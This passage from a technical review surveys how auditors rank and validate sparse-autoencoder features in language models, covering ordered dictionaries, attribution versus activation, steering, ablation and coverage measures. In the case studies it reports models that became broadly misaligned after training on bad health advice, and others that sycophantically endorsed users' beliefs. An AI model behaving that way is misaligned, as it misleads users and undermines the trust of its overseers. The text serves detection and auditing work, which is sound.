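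The conclusion is that any global minimum of the loss has the true features in exactly that numbering.

The proof begins with a lemma that a minimum of the whole loss must also reconstruct the data perfectly when all $n$ features are available. An established uniqueness result then shows that the learned dictionary equals the true one up to the order of its features. To rule out any other order, Wang, Quach and colleagues point out that the true features are numbered by frequency, and that only the identity permutation preserves this numbering. But the frequency order is an assumption about how to number the true features, and nothing in the proof shows that the learned dictionary has to preserve it.

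Minimizing the loss can put a less frequent feature first. Suppose $K = 1$ and there are two perpendicular features. Feature A is active on 60% of tokens with strength 1, and feature B is active on the other 40% with strength 2. If A comes first, the one-feature prefix misses B, and the average squared error is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If B comes first, the error is 0.6, so minimizing the loss puts B first. For perpendicular features like these, position depends on frequency multiplied by squared strength.

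The lemma fails too. Its proof reduces any remaining error by tilting the last feature's direction slightly, and assumes that some tilt helps. But at a minimum of the loss, there may be no tilt that helps. For example, if both features have strength 1, their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the two prefixes have equal weight, then the true dictionary with A first has a loss of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Using A's direction for the B tokens as well leaves a squared error of 0.36 on each of them, for a loss of 0.144, and a direction between A and B reduces the loss to about 0.096. The best solution merges the two features and leaves the second slot unused. The theorem is therefore false as stated, and the example shows that early positions favour a blend that covers many cases roughly over a precise feature that covers fewer.

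### How well the order holds up in experiments

Theory aside, Wang, Quach and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a known answer: 100 features in 80 dimensions, five active per example, with a few features much more common than the rest. They matched each learned feature to a true one and measured two things. Recovery is the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs. Orderedness is the rank correlation between the two sets of positions,

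$$\text{Ord} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(j-\mu(j)\big)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $\mu(j)$ is the position of feature $j$'s match. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders about 0. These are the averages over ten seeds:

| Dictionary | Orderedness | Recovery | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.016 | 0.479 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.119 | 0.502 | 0.034 |
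| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.054 | 0.480 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.734 | 0.814 | 0.007 |

The gap between 0.734 and 0.119 is large, but the standard deviation given for the fixed Matryoshka runs is 0.673, five to nine times that of any other method. Either those runs varied a great deal or the number is a misprint. The test also could not separate frequency from strength, because all the true features had strengths drawn from the same distribution.

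The reconstruction column also shows the ordered dictionary doing better than the ordinary one, which is odd because a constrained method should not reconstruct better than an unconstrained one. This surprised Wang, Quach and colleagues enough that they ran a second test, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, in which the ordered dictionary had the higher reconstruction error. When the features were about equally common, the ordered dictionary also lost its advantage in recovery. All the methods except the older penalty-based one recovered the true features about equally well, with similarities near 0.9. The ordering effect remained, with the ordered dictionary's orderedness at about 0.5.

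Real models have no true feature order to compare with, so the researchers compared dictionaries trained from different seeds. For Gemma-2-2B, they trained nine dictionaries per method, each with 4,096 features. Orderedness between pairs of ordered dictionaries reached almost 0.8. For the fixed Matryoshka version, it was near zero over the first 128 features, which formed a single block, and around 0.5 beyond them.

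Results for stability, the average similarity of matched features across seeds, were more mixed. The leading features of the ordered dictionaries matched better than those of the random-prefix Matryoshka dictionaries, but the advantage disappeared somewhere between feature 1,024 and feature 2,048. The published figures are averages over all features up to each cutoff, so individual features probably fell behind sooner. Over the whole dictionary, both Matryoshka versions were more stable than the ordered one. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the ordered version lost its advantage over the random-prefix version at about feature 128, and the fixed-prefix version was more stable than the ordered one.

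Wang, Quach and colleagues trained pairs of ordered dictionaries for Pythia-70M on different text collections but from the same seed, and found orderedness close to 1 and stability of 0.8. They suspect that the later features agreed because training had barely moved them from their shared starting point, and comparisons with the untrained dictionaries support this. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that dictionaries trained on different text learn the same features.

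The ordered dictionaries seemed to leave fewer gaps. Features from a 65,536-feature dictionary were inserted one at a time into a 4,096-feature dictionary of the same type. If an insertion improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing something. The reconstruction improved for 74% of features with ordinary dictionaries and 34% with ordered ones.

### Distilling a core of 197 features

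All of these losses measure reconstruction, and none measures what the model does with its activations. Martin-Linares and Ling bring the model's output into the selection. Their Distilled Matryoshka sparse autoencoder is the product of repeated training on Gemma-2-2B, starting from a published Matryoshka dictionary of about 65,000 features. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. Score the features in the smallest prefix by attribution to the model's next-token loss, using the 0.99 quantile over tokens.
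2. Sort them, and keep the smallest set whose scores add up to 90% of the total. This set is the new core.
3. Start a new dictionary with the core at the front. Copy and freeze the core's encoder directions, and reset everything else, including the whole decoder.
4. Train the new dictionary, with the core included in every prefix, and return to the scoring.

After seven cycles, Martin-Linares and Ling kept the features that were in both of the last two cores. There were 197.

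The 197 features are the overlap between two sets that each met the 90% threshold, so they may not meet it themselves. The threshold applied only to the candidates in each round, which were the existing core and the smallest prefix. The tens of thousands of later features were never candidates. The total was a sum of high quantiles, not a share of the loss. The result therefore doesn't show that 197 features explain 90% of what the model does.

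The core does contain useful directions. When Martin-Linares and Ling froze random directions in place of the distilled ones, the new dictionary stopped using them during training, whereas the distilled core stayed active. But persistence from one cycle to the next is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each dictionary was given its core's encoder directions. A feature in the final overlap was selected again after the researchers copied it, but no fresh run had to find it independently. The copies can also change, because each cycle relearns their thresholds and decoder directions, so a label written in one cycle may not fit the next.

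The size of the core also depends on the settings. In shorter trials, many features carried over between cycles only when the target was 160 or 320 active features per token. Few carried over at targets of 20 to 80, and training could collapse at 640.

### A theory of which features come first

Ordinary sparse dictionaries, trained without nested losses, may also learn the common features reliably. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that these dictionaries already learn the most prevalent features first, meaning that a small dictionary contains the most prevalent features and a larger one adds less prevalent ones. This order appears across dictionaries of different sizes, not in the positions of features within one dictionary.

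The theory, published in October 2026, supposes that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with at most $K$ active on any input. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and number the features from most to least prevalent. For a dictionary of size $n$, the tail mass is the combined prevalence of everything that comes after the first $n$:

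$$T(n) = \sum_{j>n} p_j$$

The main theorem says that the dictionary recovers feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(n)$$

for some constant $C$ that does not depend on $n$. Roughly, a dictionary with a near-optimal loss cannot afford to miss a feature that is more common than all the excluded ones put together. The theorem requires the dictionary to use the right $K$, and no feature may always appear together with another. A second theorem relaxes that condition for hierarchies, such as a feature for food that is active whenever the one for potatoes is. Peng and colleagues published computer-checked versions of their results.

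The guarantee is modest. If prevalence falls as $1/i^2$, the tail mass is proportional to about $1/n$. With $C = 1$, a dictionary of 4,096 features is then guaranteed to contain only the 64 most prevalent features, and one of 131,072 only the top 362. In simulations, the dictionaries recovered a much larger share.

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in all five larger sizes, and more prevalent features were more likely to persist. Dictionaries trained on different text collections shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For PCA, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15%, so its order, though perfect, depends largely on the data sample.

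They also found that about 11,000 features of the largest dictionaries, or roughly 8%, matched across the two embedding models. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, the ICML 2026 version, lists such agreement as a fourth prediction.

The results suggest another explanation for the problem that Matryoshka training addresses, which is that general features may go missing because $K$ is too small. A feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionaries grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest ones, the dip disappeared. If $K$ is the cause, a large enough dictionary with a suitable $K$ would keep general features without any nesting. Nobody has yet run these tests on the residual stream of a text-generating model, where auditors take their readings and where ordinary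 dictionaries often vary considerably with the seed.

### Frequent features and audits

All these methods favour general and frequent features, which an auditor has no particular reason to do. In the earlier example, the model declined to help with a contract while flattering the user. If each feature were as strong on ordinary text as on that prompt, frequency times squared strength would be 400 for the position marker, 86 for the comma feature, 3.2 for law, 0.036 for refusal and 0.002 for flattery. A dictionary in this order would put the flattery feature last of the five, while attribution put it second.

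Using the model's loss, as Martin-Linares and Ling do, changes this only a little. They measure attribution to next-token prediction over a broad collection of text, so a feature ranks high if it often helps predict ordinary writing. A feature that matters only when the model deceives someone would rarely be active on such text, so its quantile score would probably be zero.

An order can also be specific to each input. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an autoencoder that picks features one at a time, because existing dictionaries, including Matryoshka ones, failed to reproduce some hierarchical structure in their tests. The autoencoder takes the feature that best fits the activation vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process with what remains. A feature that is rare overall can therefore come first on the one prompt where it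 is strong. But the order still depends on the size of each contribution to the activation vector, and a large contribution may have little effect on the reply.

An auditor can ignore the built-in order and rank the features of a Matryoshka or ordered dictionary by attribution. A Matryoshka dictionary is useful for this because its general features have fewer gaps and their labels should be more accurate. In an ordered dictionary, the features of a rare behaviour are likely to be in the later positions, so the auditor would be relying on the positions where the dictionaries that Wang, Quach and colleagues trained agreed least between seeds.

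## Whether a highly ranked feature causes the behaviour

If a deception feature is third on the list, the auditor will want to say that it contributed to the model's reply. That claim depends on the first of the four premises, that features with high scores change the reply when someone removes or amplifies them. Researchers test this premise by scoring every feature with a method that takes little compute, intervening on the features one at a time, and comparing the ranking by score with the ranking by measured effect.

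### The Kobe Bryant prompt

Templeton and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They gave the model the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured its preference for "Sacramento", the right answer, over "Albany", the most likely wrong answer. Then they ablated every active feature in turn. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which are roughly the steps a person would take to find the answer.

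The features for most of these steps ranked low by activation strength. The Lakers feature ranked 70th, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd, so an auditor reading the 50 most active features would have missed all three. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effect, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution scores. Attribution scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the ablation effects.

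Templeton and colleagues also checked whether attribution was identifying the steps for this question or just anything related to Bryant. When they asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team (the answer is Boston), the Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

The researchers call the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". With a different word in place of "Albany", the top features sometimes concerned trivia questions or geography in general, perhaps because these features led the model to name a city at all. On some other prompts, attribution and ablation found mainly features for the input or output words and no intermediate steps. Ranking by activation did better on a sentence about a man who wants to be alone and feels sad. The most active feature was also the top one by attribution, once the researchers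 ignored features for the start of the text. The next two were for the words "be" and "alone". The Bryant prompt shows that ranking by activation can fail badly, but a single chosen prompt is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

### Why activations alone cannot settle it

More prompts would not remove the problem entirely. Suppose two features are always active together, at equal strength, and the model's output depends only on the second. Both features will predict the output perfectly in the recorded activations and outputs, but ablating the first will not change the output.

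Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Let $m(x)$ be the output that the auditor measures, as a function of the activation vector $x$, and let $x_1$ be one of the observed vectors. Choose any direction $\zeta$ that is perpendicular to all the differences between observed vectors, and define a second function

$$m_\zeta(x) = m(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero for every observed vector, so $m$ and $m_\zeta$ fit the data equally well and give the same correlations, differences in means and probe weights. But if an intervention changes the activation vector by $\bar\delta$ on average, its first-order effects under the two functions differ by $\bar\delta \cdot \zeta$. Unless $\bar\delta$ is a combination of the observed differences, this term can be any number, so the data determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect. In their experiments, nearly all of a typical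 steering edit lay outside the observed differences, which is unsurprising because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time in a space with thousands of dimensions.

An auditor with access to the model can get the missing information by computing the gradient. Correlations could still be a good guide in practice despite the proof, so the measurements matter more. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as factual recall and simple arithmetic. When they ablated single features, attribution predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and a last-token probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% because a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and the probe predicts zero for any feature that is inactive on the last token.

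A fairer test compares the features each score would select. Guo and colleagues picked up to ten features per task with each method and ablated them together on new prompts. For every model and task, the features chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights. Attribution did better than FDFI, a statistical method that allows for dependence between features, in three models and worse in Gemma-2-2B.

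Attribution was less dependable at finding the strongest feature. The researchers took FDFI's candidates and steered with each one at its highest observed activation. In total across the four models, attribution had ranked the strongest feature first in 16 of 28 cases, FDFI in 3 and the probe in 1. Attribution did best, but an auditor who read only its first choice would have missed the strongest feature in 12 cases.

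### OpenAI's two case studies

The tests so far concern facts and word choice. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared rankings on the kind of behaviour an auditor looks for. Their first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had then become misaligned much more broadly. They collected prompts to which it sometimes gave a misaligned answer and sometimes an acceptable one, and sampled 35 pairs of answers, each pair from the same prompt. They then made two lists:

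- the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution between the misaligned and the acceptable answers;
- the 100 features with the largest difference in activation between the misaligned model and a separate, aligned one.

The researchers separately tested the features on both lists by steering. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model to see whether bad answers became rarer, and amplified it in the aligned model to see whether bad answers appeared. GPT-5 graded the results. More features on the attribution list than on the other list could steer the models, in both directions, and the average change was larger. Many of the features near the top promoted words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent".

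The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The attribution list again did better in both directions, using the same procedure with 148 pairs of answers.

Some of this advantage may not come from gradients. The activation list comes from comparing two models, while the attribution list comes from comparing two answers from one model to the same prompt, which removes many irrelevant differences. Ranking features by activation differences between paired answers would have separated the effect of gradients from the effect of pairing. The result still helps an auditor choose between the existing methods, and attribution has the practical advantage of needing only the suspect model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training, which changes many things besides the behaviour in question. They also recommend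 computing attribution on answers the model itself has written, because the aim is to find what produced them.

The same feature came first on both attribution lists. Amplifying it increased misaligned answers by 53% in the first study and undesirable validation by 40% in the second, more than any other feature on any of the lists. These are presumably percentage points, since the model in the first steering test showed no misalignment beforehand. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature and were surprised that one feature could drive such different behaviours. One possible explanation is that the feature simply makes almost any answer more extreme, and graders mark extreme answers down under both sets of instructions. Steering shows that the feature has these effects, but not which of the two models' faults it represents, if either.

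### Scores that explain a probe

All the attributions above use the gradient of the language model's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested scores that explain a probe instead. They took the 116 GPT-2 features left after their filters and steered with each one at the last token of a film review. As the measure of the effect, they used the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The rank correlations were:

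| Score | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights, linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

Only the correlations of 0.256, 0.410 and 0.279 were statistically significant. SHAP values contain some information about how much a feature matters but none about the direction of its effect, while probe weights contain some information about direction but none about how much the feature matters. Even the significant correlations are weak. None survived statistical correction when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on samples of 20 features, although a sample that small could easily miss a real but modest effect.

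In the neural-network probe, SHAP and the two gradient-based scores agreed much more closely with one another than with the measured effects. Agreement between two such rankings is therefore poor evidence that either is correct, because both describe the same probe.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the right answer. They either added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence or deleted the one emotional word from a review. Then they calculated how often a score ranked a feature whose activation had changed higher than a feature chosen at random. SHAP did so 79% of the time for additions but only 52% for deletions, where guessing gives 50%. Yet GPT-2's preference still moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word makes small changes to many features, each too small to detect. They warn against concluding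 that no feature is responsible when an ablation has no effect.

### When a feature matters for everything

Robot-control models allow a more physical test, since the robot either completes its task or doesn't. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* applies this test to three feature rankings. OpenVLA, an openly available model, completed 68% of its simulated tasks without intervention. The researchers then set the top five features of each ranking to zero, one at a time. Success fell by an average of 19.2 percentage points for features tied to events such as a grasp, but by only 4.2 points for those most active around the events and 4.5 for those most active over the whole task. Zeroing random features made no real difference. Ranking by timing evidently identified important features that ranking by average activation missed, and the event ranking shared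 just 5% of its features with the other two.

The advantage disappeared in a second model, π0.5. In the part that processes images and instructions, intervening on the top features of any ranking lowered success by less than 3 points on average. In the part that produces the movements, intervening on the top features of all three rankings lowered success by 81 to 96 points from a baseline of 96, compared with 1 to 23 points for random features. Average activation was a good guide there. An easily computed score may therefore work in one model, or one part of a model, but not in another.

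Ablating a feature can also have a large effect that isn't specific to the behaviour being studied. When the researchers removed features they had selected for one task's events, success on other tasks fell by nearly the same amount, probably because those features help with movement in general. Similarly, a language model might stop giving deceptive replies only because the ablation has damaged its ability to write coherent replies of any kind. Auditors therefore need to test ordinary prompts as well, and ideally ablate other features of similar strength for comparison.

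### Whether the label describes the effect

Even if the score is right and the feature causes the behaviour, the label the auditor reads may contain little information about the feature's effect on the output, because labels usually describe the texts that activate a feature.

The provocative feature has three different descriptions. GPT-5 labelled it as long political argument about policy, ideology and public affairs, based on the texts that activate it most. The words it promotes include "screaming", "unacceptable", "revolt" and "evil". GPT-5 described answers steered with the feature as aggressive and incendiary, often with violent rhetoric. An auditor who had only the first description might well dismiss the feature as a sign that the prompts mentioned politics, although it was the strongest cause of misalignment that Dupre la Tour and Mossing found.

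Some labels don't even describe the activating texts correctly. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia. A feature labelled "web development instructions" did not activate on texts written to match that label, but responded to the programming language Dart. Another, labelled as third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both mistakes are easy to make from a handful of excerpts. *DECODE* (2026) points out that nobody has a correct set of labels to compare with, and that a bad label can come from the autoencoder, the model that writes the labels or the metric that scores them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a 2026 critique of feature extraction and steering, adds that nothing in training keeps features distinct, so several can have sensible labels but no clear difference between them.

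Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether dictionaries with better labels are also better for steering. They trained 90 dictionaries on three models. The interpretability score was a language model's accuracy at predicting, from a feature's label, which texts would activate it. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combined grades for expressing the intended concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two scores was 0.298, so in about 65% of pairs, the dictionary with better labels was also better for steering.

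The relationship was strongest among dictionaries with about 50 active features per token, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. Wang, Hu and colleagues then kept only features that strongly changed how confident the model was about its next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, but the improvement had almost no correlation with interpretability (−0.07). But that correlation uses the percentage improvement, which can be large simply because a dictionary started with a low score. All the comparisons are also between whole dictionaries, so a feature with a clear label may still steer better than a vaguely labelled one in the same dictionary.

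Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, suggest one reason why a good label can fail to predict a feature's effect. Some features seem to represent a piece of information, such as a country, while others take part in an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing a copying feature should make whichever word the model has to copy less likely, such as "enlarged" in one prompt and "find" in another, so no single list of promoted words can describe the feature's effect.

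To measure this, Hoang and colleagues removed a feature in $n$ different contexts and recorded the change $\Delta_a$ in the scores of all possible next tokens in each context $a$. The average agreement is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} \cos(\Delta_a, \Delta_b)$$

A feature that pushes the same words up and down in every context has a value near 1. Such features were rare in all three kinds of dictionary tested on Gemma-2-2B. The effects of features for facts often fell into a few directions, while those of features for operations mostly scattered. Removing nine of the scattered features together still cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task where the model had to learn arbitrary labels from its prompt. Accuracy was 93.6% when equally active control features were removed instead.

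The nine features also qualify the case against selecting features by activation. Hoang and colleagues chose them without using gradients, by taking features that were active on at least 90% of examples across many differently worded prompts. An auditor who looks for consistent activity across varied prompts can evidently find causes that may be missed by looking for strong activation on one prompt. This method only works for a behaviour that the auditor can already produce at will.

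### What ablation and steering establish

Several of these comparisons rely on steering, and a serious objection is that most of the activations steering creates never occur otherwise. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude began to say that it was the bridge. They had chosen the feature's label from texts that activate it, so it is impressive that the steered output matched the label. But the experiment doesn't show what the feature does at ordinary strengths, because steering this strong might create a behaviour that the feature never causes in normal use.

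One answer is to measure how unusual the steered activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this for Google's Gemma 3 by comparing each intervention with the natural variation between trials. The steered activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. The paper also treats their cosine similarity to the originals, which was above 0.99, as normal, but 90% of the natural values were between 0.997 and 1.000, so a similarity of 0.991 would be outside that range. More convincingly, the same interventions one token later moved the activations about as far from normal but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence, whereas general disruption would have affected both positions.

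Even a steered activation of normal size might produce the expected words without recreating an activation that the model uses naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests for this with a puzzle in which the model has to track a hidden state and a visible tally. If steering has changed the hidden state, the model's answers after the next move should follow from the new state. An auditor could test a deception feature in a similar way, by checking whether a steered model's later answers stay consistent with the lie.

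Ablation has a different weakness. If two features each carry enough signal to produce a refusal, removing only one changes nothing, so an auditor who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that neither causes it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's assistant persona, uses steering instead of ablation for this reason, since adding signal works even when other features carry the same information. The paper acknowledges that steering takes the model outside its normal range and that the steering strength is set by convention. It therefore relies on the direction and consistency of an effect, and counts an effect only if it appears both with and without randomness in the model's word choice.

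Removing a feature and steering along it can give completely different results. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a small artificial model that stored some pairs of concepts as opposite directions on the same line. The dictionary learned one feature for such a line. Because activations can't be negative, the feature was active for one concept and never for the other. Removing the feature while the second concept was present had exactly zero effect, but steering in the opposite direction to the feature reliably produced that concept. Five pairs behaved like this. In a published GPT-2 dictionary, Bal found close matches for 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven was never active when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

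An ablation at normal strength shows whether the model relied on a feature for this reply, with everything else left in place. Steering shows whether the model responds to the feature's direction, which it may do even if the feature was inactive when the reply was written. If ablating a suspicious, highly ranked feature stops the deception without changing ordinary answers, that is strong evidence that the feature helped cause the deception. If ablation has no effect but steering produces deception, the feature is a possible cause, and the next step is to ablate it together with other features that might have the same effect.

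## How much of a model's behaviour the leading features account for

An auditor who finds a feature that helps cause a worrying behaviour has reason for concern, even if the feature accounts for very little of that behaviour. To conclude that the model has no such problem, the auditor also has to show that the leading features together account for most of what the model does. Researchers measure that share against at least four different totals: the variance of the activations, the next-token loss, the summed attribution on a task, and performance on that task. The same features can account for a large share of one total and a small share of another.

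### Four totals

Variance is the easiest to compute. If $\hat x_N$ is the reconstruction that uses only the top $N$ features, the share of variance explained is

$$\text{FVE}(N) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat x_N)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

Computing the fraction of variance explained doesn't require running the later layers, so the measure counts variation that the model never uses as much as variation that decides the answer. One direction with very large variance can also dominate the total. Even a useless dictionary can score well. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with an unlimited number of features could give every activation vector its own feature and reconstruct each vector perfectly with one active feature.

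The next-token loss does depend on what the later layers use. The researcher replaces $x$ with its reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much worse it predicts text. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, define the loss recovered as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ the loss after setting the whole activation vector to zero.

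The choice of $H_0$ makes nearly any dictionary look good, because a model with a zeroed layer predicts very badly. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 12. The dictionary then recovers 98% of the loss, although a gap of 0.2 between two language models is large. A 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% by this measure. But Gao and colleagues also estimated that a model would need only 10% of GPT-4's training compute to match the loss of GPT-4 running on the reconstruction. Both numbers describe the full dictionary, so we should expect its top 100 features alone to do much worse.

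Attribution narrows the question to one task. If $A_i$ is the average attribution of the feature at rank $i$, the top $N$ features hold the share

$$\frac{\sum_{i \le N} |A_i|}{\sum_{i} |A_i|}$$

This total depends on the baseline the researcher measures each feature against. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method requires such choices. Some methods, including integrated gradients, guarantee that the signed attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. The absolute values have no such guarantee, so their sum doesn't correspond to any quantity the model produces.

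The last total is performance on the task itself, and there are two ways to test it. A sufficiency test keeps the chosen features and sets everything else to its average. A necessity test does the reverse. Let $m(M)$ be the intact model's score on the task, $m(C)$ the score when only the set $C$ is left in place, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score when nothing is. The usual measure of sufficiency is

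$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines completeness by applying the same formula to everything outside $C$. The ideal value is 0, because removing a complete set should leave no performance. Both tests intervene on the model, so they come closest of these measures to what an auditor means by accounting for a behaviour.

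### Why the shares disagree

When features have opposite signs, a set's share of the absolute attribution can differ from the share of the net effect it reproduces (its faithfulness), even if features don't interact and attribution is exact. Suppose one feature raises the log-probability of a reply by 6, a second lowers it by 5, a third raises it by 3, and many small features raise it by 2 in total. The net effect is 6 and the sum of absolute values is 16. The top two features account for 11 of the 16, or 69% of the absolute attribution, but keeping only those two gives an effect of 1 out of 6, a faithfulness of 17%. Keeping only the first and third gives 150%, because the feature that lowers the log-probability is gone.

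When features interact, a feature can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, or the reverse. If a model gives the right answer only when features A and B are both active, keeping A alone preserves none of the performance, and removing A destroys all of it. If either feature is enough by itself, keeping A alone preserves all of the performance, and removing A changes nothing.

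Backup mechanisms produce this second pattern in real models. Some components contribute little until an experimenter removes the main ones, and then perform their function instead. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* checks for these backups by removing the main components and then testing whether apparently weak ones have become necessary.

An auditor who wants to rule out harmful features needs to test both whether a set of features is sufficient for a reply and whether removing the set changes the reply. Even if a set of harmless features is sufficient, a harmful feature may also have contributed to the reply. If removing the whole set leaves the reply unchanged, the model can also produce it using features that the auditor hasn't read.

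Finally, the percentage depends on how a researcher handles the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that no feature represents. They can leave it in place while testing a set of features, remove it, or treat it as another component with its own attribution. If the percentage is a share of the attribution summed over features, the total excludes the error, so a list that covers 90% of that total may cover much less of what the later layers receive.

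### Names and years in GPT-2 Small

The most detailed recent coverage curves come from *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026). The study trained GPT-2 Small further, then fitted a dictionary of 12,288 features to its residual stream about two-thirds of the way through the model. It used two tasks. In the first, the model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and Tom went to the museum, Tom gave a letter to", where the answer is the name that has appeared only once. In the second, the model is given the year something started and must supply the last two digits of a later year.

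On the name task, 1,612 features were active at the relevant tokens. The top 48 accounted for 50% of the absolute attribution, the top 193 for 80%, and the top 343 for 90%. On the year task, 563 features were active, and the top 14, 54 and 90 accounted for the same shares. With the same model and dictionary, an auditor who reads the top 50 features would cover about half of the attribution on the name task and nearly 80% on the year task.

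The curves flatten quickly. On the name task, going from 80% to 90% takes 150 more features, about three times as many as the first 50% takes. The other 1,269 features account for the last 10%, an average of 0.008% each. The study averaged over 1,000 prompts before taking absolute values, so these 1,269 can include features that matter a great deal on some prompts.

The study also trained a version of the model to withstand small disturbances to its word embeddings. This robust model needed fewer features, 276 instead of 343, to reach 90% of the attribution on names. If coverage by attribution predicted coverage of performance, the robust model should also have had a smaller circuit, which is a set of components and connections sufficient for the task. The study looked for circuits among the 32,491 connections between the model's own parts, without using the dictionary:

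| Faithfulness | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the robust model needed about twice as many connections as the ordinary model, but at 95% it needed an eighth as many. These numbers are rough because the study tried only certain circuit sizes, but the differences are large enough for the reversal to be real. In the ordinary model, going from 85% to 95% means enlarging the circuit from 3% of all connections to about half.

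*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used the same name task with the original GPT-2 Small, and its results suggest a very different answer about how much a short list of features can account for. Munigety trained a dictionary of only 1,024 features on 2,000 prompts of this kind and picked out 15 features that were strongly active when one particular name was the right answer. An auditor would probably have picked them too, because their labels describe the task exactly. Together they explained 30.7% of the variance, but when Munigety removed all 15, the model still got 98.4% of the answers right.

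The low share of variance comes from how Munigety chose the features. The 10 most active features on each prompt explained 84% of the variance and the top 20 explained 95%, so 15 features chosen by activation would have covered about three times as much. But those 15 could differ from prompt to prompt, and many may have represented the place, the object or the sentence structure instead of the answer.

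Munigety concludes from the 98.4% accuracy that the model has redundant routes to the answer. That may well be right, but this test is weak evidence for it. Each feature mattered mainly for its own name, so on most prompts removing 15 features meant removing one relevant feature and 14 irrelevant ones. Accuracy is also a coarse measure here. It was 98.4% whether one feature or 15 were removed, even though the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one fell from 3.71 to 3.33.

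The features were also not the most likely causes. Among the ten that Munigety tested separately, the more exclusively a feature responded to its name, the less its removal tended to matter (a correlation of −0.56). Hoang and colleagues chose nine features because they were active across many differently worded prompts, and removing them together had a far larger effect. So the number of features in a necessity test means little unless the reader also knows how the researcher chose them.

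Munigety also reworded the prompts. The features stayed active, but removing one lowered the preference for its name by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 for the original wording. For names outside the original set, other features were most active. A coverage figure may therefore hold only for the prompts used to measure it, even for one task in one model.

### Circuits of features and circuits of neurons

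The best evidence in 2024 that a few features could account for a behaviour came from Marks and colleagues. To test subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, they trained a dictionary for each kind of output in each layer and ranked the features by attribution. Fewer than 100 components preserved most of the model's performance, whereas preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Removing just a few features eliminated the performance, but hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect.

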